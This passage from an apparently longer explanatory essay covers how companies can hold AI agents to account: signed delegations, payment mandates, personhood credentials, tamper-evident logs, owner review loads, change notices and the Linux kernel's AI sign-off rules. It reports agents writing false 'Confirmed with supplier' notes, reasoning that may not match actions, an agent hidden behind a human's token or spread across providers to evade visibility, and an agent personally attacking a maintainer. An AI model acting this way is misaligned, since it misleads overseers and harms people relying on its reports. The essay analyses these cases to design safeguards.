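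If Dana's company had required a signed delegation at every step, it would have seen that nobody had authorised the freelancer to use an agent. But this works only if the freelancer discloses the agent. A freelancer who wanted to hide the agent could let it use their own token.

Payment systems are also adopting signed permissions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, the user signs a mandate that matches the contents of one transaction, so an agent can't use it to make a different payment. But Dana's manager could still have signed a valid mandate to pay $48,000 into the fraudster's account.

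*Provable Authority* proposes a further protocol that rechecks the evidence for an authorisation whenever someone relies on it, and reserves money against a spending limit before allowing a payment. If the daily limit were $50,000 and two requests for $48,000 each arrived at the same time, either would be within the limit on its own, but the system would reserve money for one and refuse the other. The protocol checks people and agents against the same record of who may do what, so it would limit Dana whether Dana is a person or an agent.

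### Proving that someone is human

Labels, IDs and delegation tokens all require an agent's operator to cooperate. With personhood credentials, people instead prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that an issuer gives to someone it believes is a real person, with a limit of one per person from each issuer. Other services can then ask users for evidence that they hold a credential, and the design aims to protect users' privacy.

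The scheme could help against large numbers of fake accounts, because an operator with 50 agents would struggle to get 50 credentials from the same issuer. It would do less about a single account like Dana's, because the freelancer is a real person who could enrol honestly, log in every morning and let an agent do the work. A credential would show that a person holds the account, but not that a person phoned the supplier. People could also lend or sell their credentials, much as helpers in the North Korean schemes hosted laptops for workers overseas.

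Privacy is useful to someone who wants to post anonymously online, but a company investigating fraud needs to know whom to question. South and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by linking an agent's delegation to a person whose identity, or at least personhood, has been verified. A company that needs a name has to verify identity. Either way, the burden of proof falls on human workers, including those who lack the right documents.

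### Logs that nobody can quietly alter

A useful log of Dana's work would include the emails Dana read, the instructions and model version, every action Dana took, and every human approval. But whoever runs an agent usually keeps its log and may want to change it after a loss. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging among the topics NIST wants advice on.

One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Suppose entry 43 in Dana's log is the false note and entry 44 is the manager's approval. If somebody changes "Confirmed with supplier" to "Not yet confirmed", the hash of entry 43 no longer matches the copy in entry 44. The staffing firm could hide this by recalculating every later hash. But if it had sent the company the latest hash each evening, the altered log would not match the hashes the company held.

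A hash chain can reveal that somebody changed a log entry, but not that the entry was false to begin with, such as "Confirmed with supplier" when the agent never contacted the supplier. An agent's written reasoning doesn't solve this, since it may not reflect why the agent acted. A better check is to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor its operator controls, such as the phone company's list of calls.

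Many products don't provide enough information for this kind of investigation. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while 6 showed only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Dana's job probably won't be covered even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not paying a company's suppliers.

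### A human owner with time to look

The May 2026 version of the framework from Singapore's IMDA advises companies to tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and to manage all these identities centrally. If the supervisor is an agent, someone still has to be accountable for it.

Dana would need more than one owner. The freelancer could explain the agent's instructions, and the staffing firm could explain why it chose the freelancer, but neither could explain why the company let a manager approve the payment without evidence of a call.

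Naming an owner for AI agents is easier than giving that person enough time to check their work. Suppose one person owns 40 agents and each takes 50 actions a day that should be checked. At a minute each, checking all 2,000 would take 33 hours. An owner with two hours a day for checking could cover only 6% of them. If the company blamed this person for every missed error, it would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

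Asking the owner to approve everything can backfire, because frequent requests from an agent can teach people to click "allow" without thinking. NIST compares this to attacks that send people so many login requests that they eventually accept one. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. If an owner approved 300 changes in an average of four seconds each, the company should question both the owner and whoever gave one person that many to approve.

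A company can reserve the owner's time for important decisions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% require an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. New bank details should at least require approval, because a company may never recover money paid to a fraudster.

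### Notice when the worker behind an account changes

In the earlier example, a manager who checked one invoice in ten needed 21 months on average to catch the first error after an error-prone worker took over an account. A manager who was told of the change and went back to checking every invoice would need about two months.

A staffing firm knows when it replaces one of its own clerks, but it may not know when a developer updates the model behind a freelancer's agent. Everyone in the chain therefore needs a duty to give notice of changes to the agent's model, instructions or tools. IMDA also recommends procedures for managing changes, because small ones can have outsized effects.

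Managers will start to ignore notices if they arrive every week, so each should come with a test result. The operator could keep ten old requests to change bank details and run every new version on them in a copy of the system. If the new version writes false notes 30% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Finding rare faults takes larger tests. If the agent writes false notes 1% of the time, a test of ten requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

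Notices about human workers can be much simpler. The company needs to know that another clerk took over on 3 March, but not that the first clerk was ill.

### How open-source projects handle AI contributors

Open-source software projects are a useful comparison because they have long accepted work from strangers. In 2004, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced sign-offs. Contributors add a line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and maintainers who pass it on add their own. Anyone can see who handled the code on its way into the kernel.

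The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding sign-offs. A human must review the code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model version. Git, the software that stores the kernel's history, links changes with hashes, so anyone with a copy can detect later alterations.

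These rules still depend on honesty. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued in January 2026 that people who submit worthless AI-generated code won't label it. Requiring a human sign-off helps somewhat, because maintainers can reject future work from someone who signed carelessly. They can also test the code, which Dana's manager can't do with a note.

The matplotlib dispute described earlier began in February 2026, when the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's code change because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. He knew it was an agent because its website said so. The operator later contacted him anonymously. According to Shambaugh's blog, the operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

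The agent had a consistent name, its own login and a disclosure on its website, but nobody could quickly find the person able to stop it. GitHub's terms required a human to be responsible for the account, but not to give their name publicly. Requiring a human sign-off would have let matplotlib reject the code without a debate about AI, but it would not have prevented the agent's personal attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published that on its own blog.

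### Public labels or sealed records

A company that doesn't know which of its workers are AI agents may subject people to rules meant for agents. Recording everything a program reads and writes is a normal way to find faults, but doing the same to a clerk is surveillance and may reveal an illness, a conversation with a union or a search for another job. The company can avoid much of this by recording changes to supplier accounts and calls to suppliers, without using a camera or logging every keystroke.

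Detailed logs also create a security risk. Dana's would contain suppliers' bank details and genuine emails, which would help a fraudster write another convincing request. Deleting logs quickly reduces the risk but can destroy evidence. The Philadelphia police learned the source of the false murder tip only after 81 days, so deleting logs after 30 days would have been too soon in a case like that.

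Public disclosure can help colleagues catch a problem before it causes a loss. A colleague who sees that an agent wrote "Confirmed with supplier" can ask about the phone call before the company pays. But disclosure can make colleagues trust honest workers less, and publishing everyone's instructions and chat histories would expose private or confidential information.

A compromise is to show coworkers whether an agent took a step and which person to contact, and to seal the rest of the records until there is an incident. An authorised investigator could then open them, and the system would log who opened them. The staffing firm shouldn't hold the only copy, because it might lose or withhold records that showed it was at fault.

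*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency have published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

But waiting for an incident leaves most bad work undiscovered. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and Dana writes a false note 30% of the time. Dana would write about 300 false notes for every fraudulent request, and nearly all of them would cause no loss that might prompt an investigation. An auditor who compared five randomly chosen notes with phone records each month would have an 83% chance of finding at least one false note that month. The auditor wouldn't need to read anyone's private messages or know whether Dana was a person or a program.
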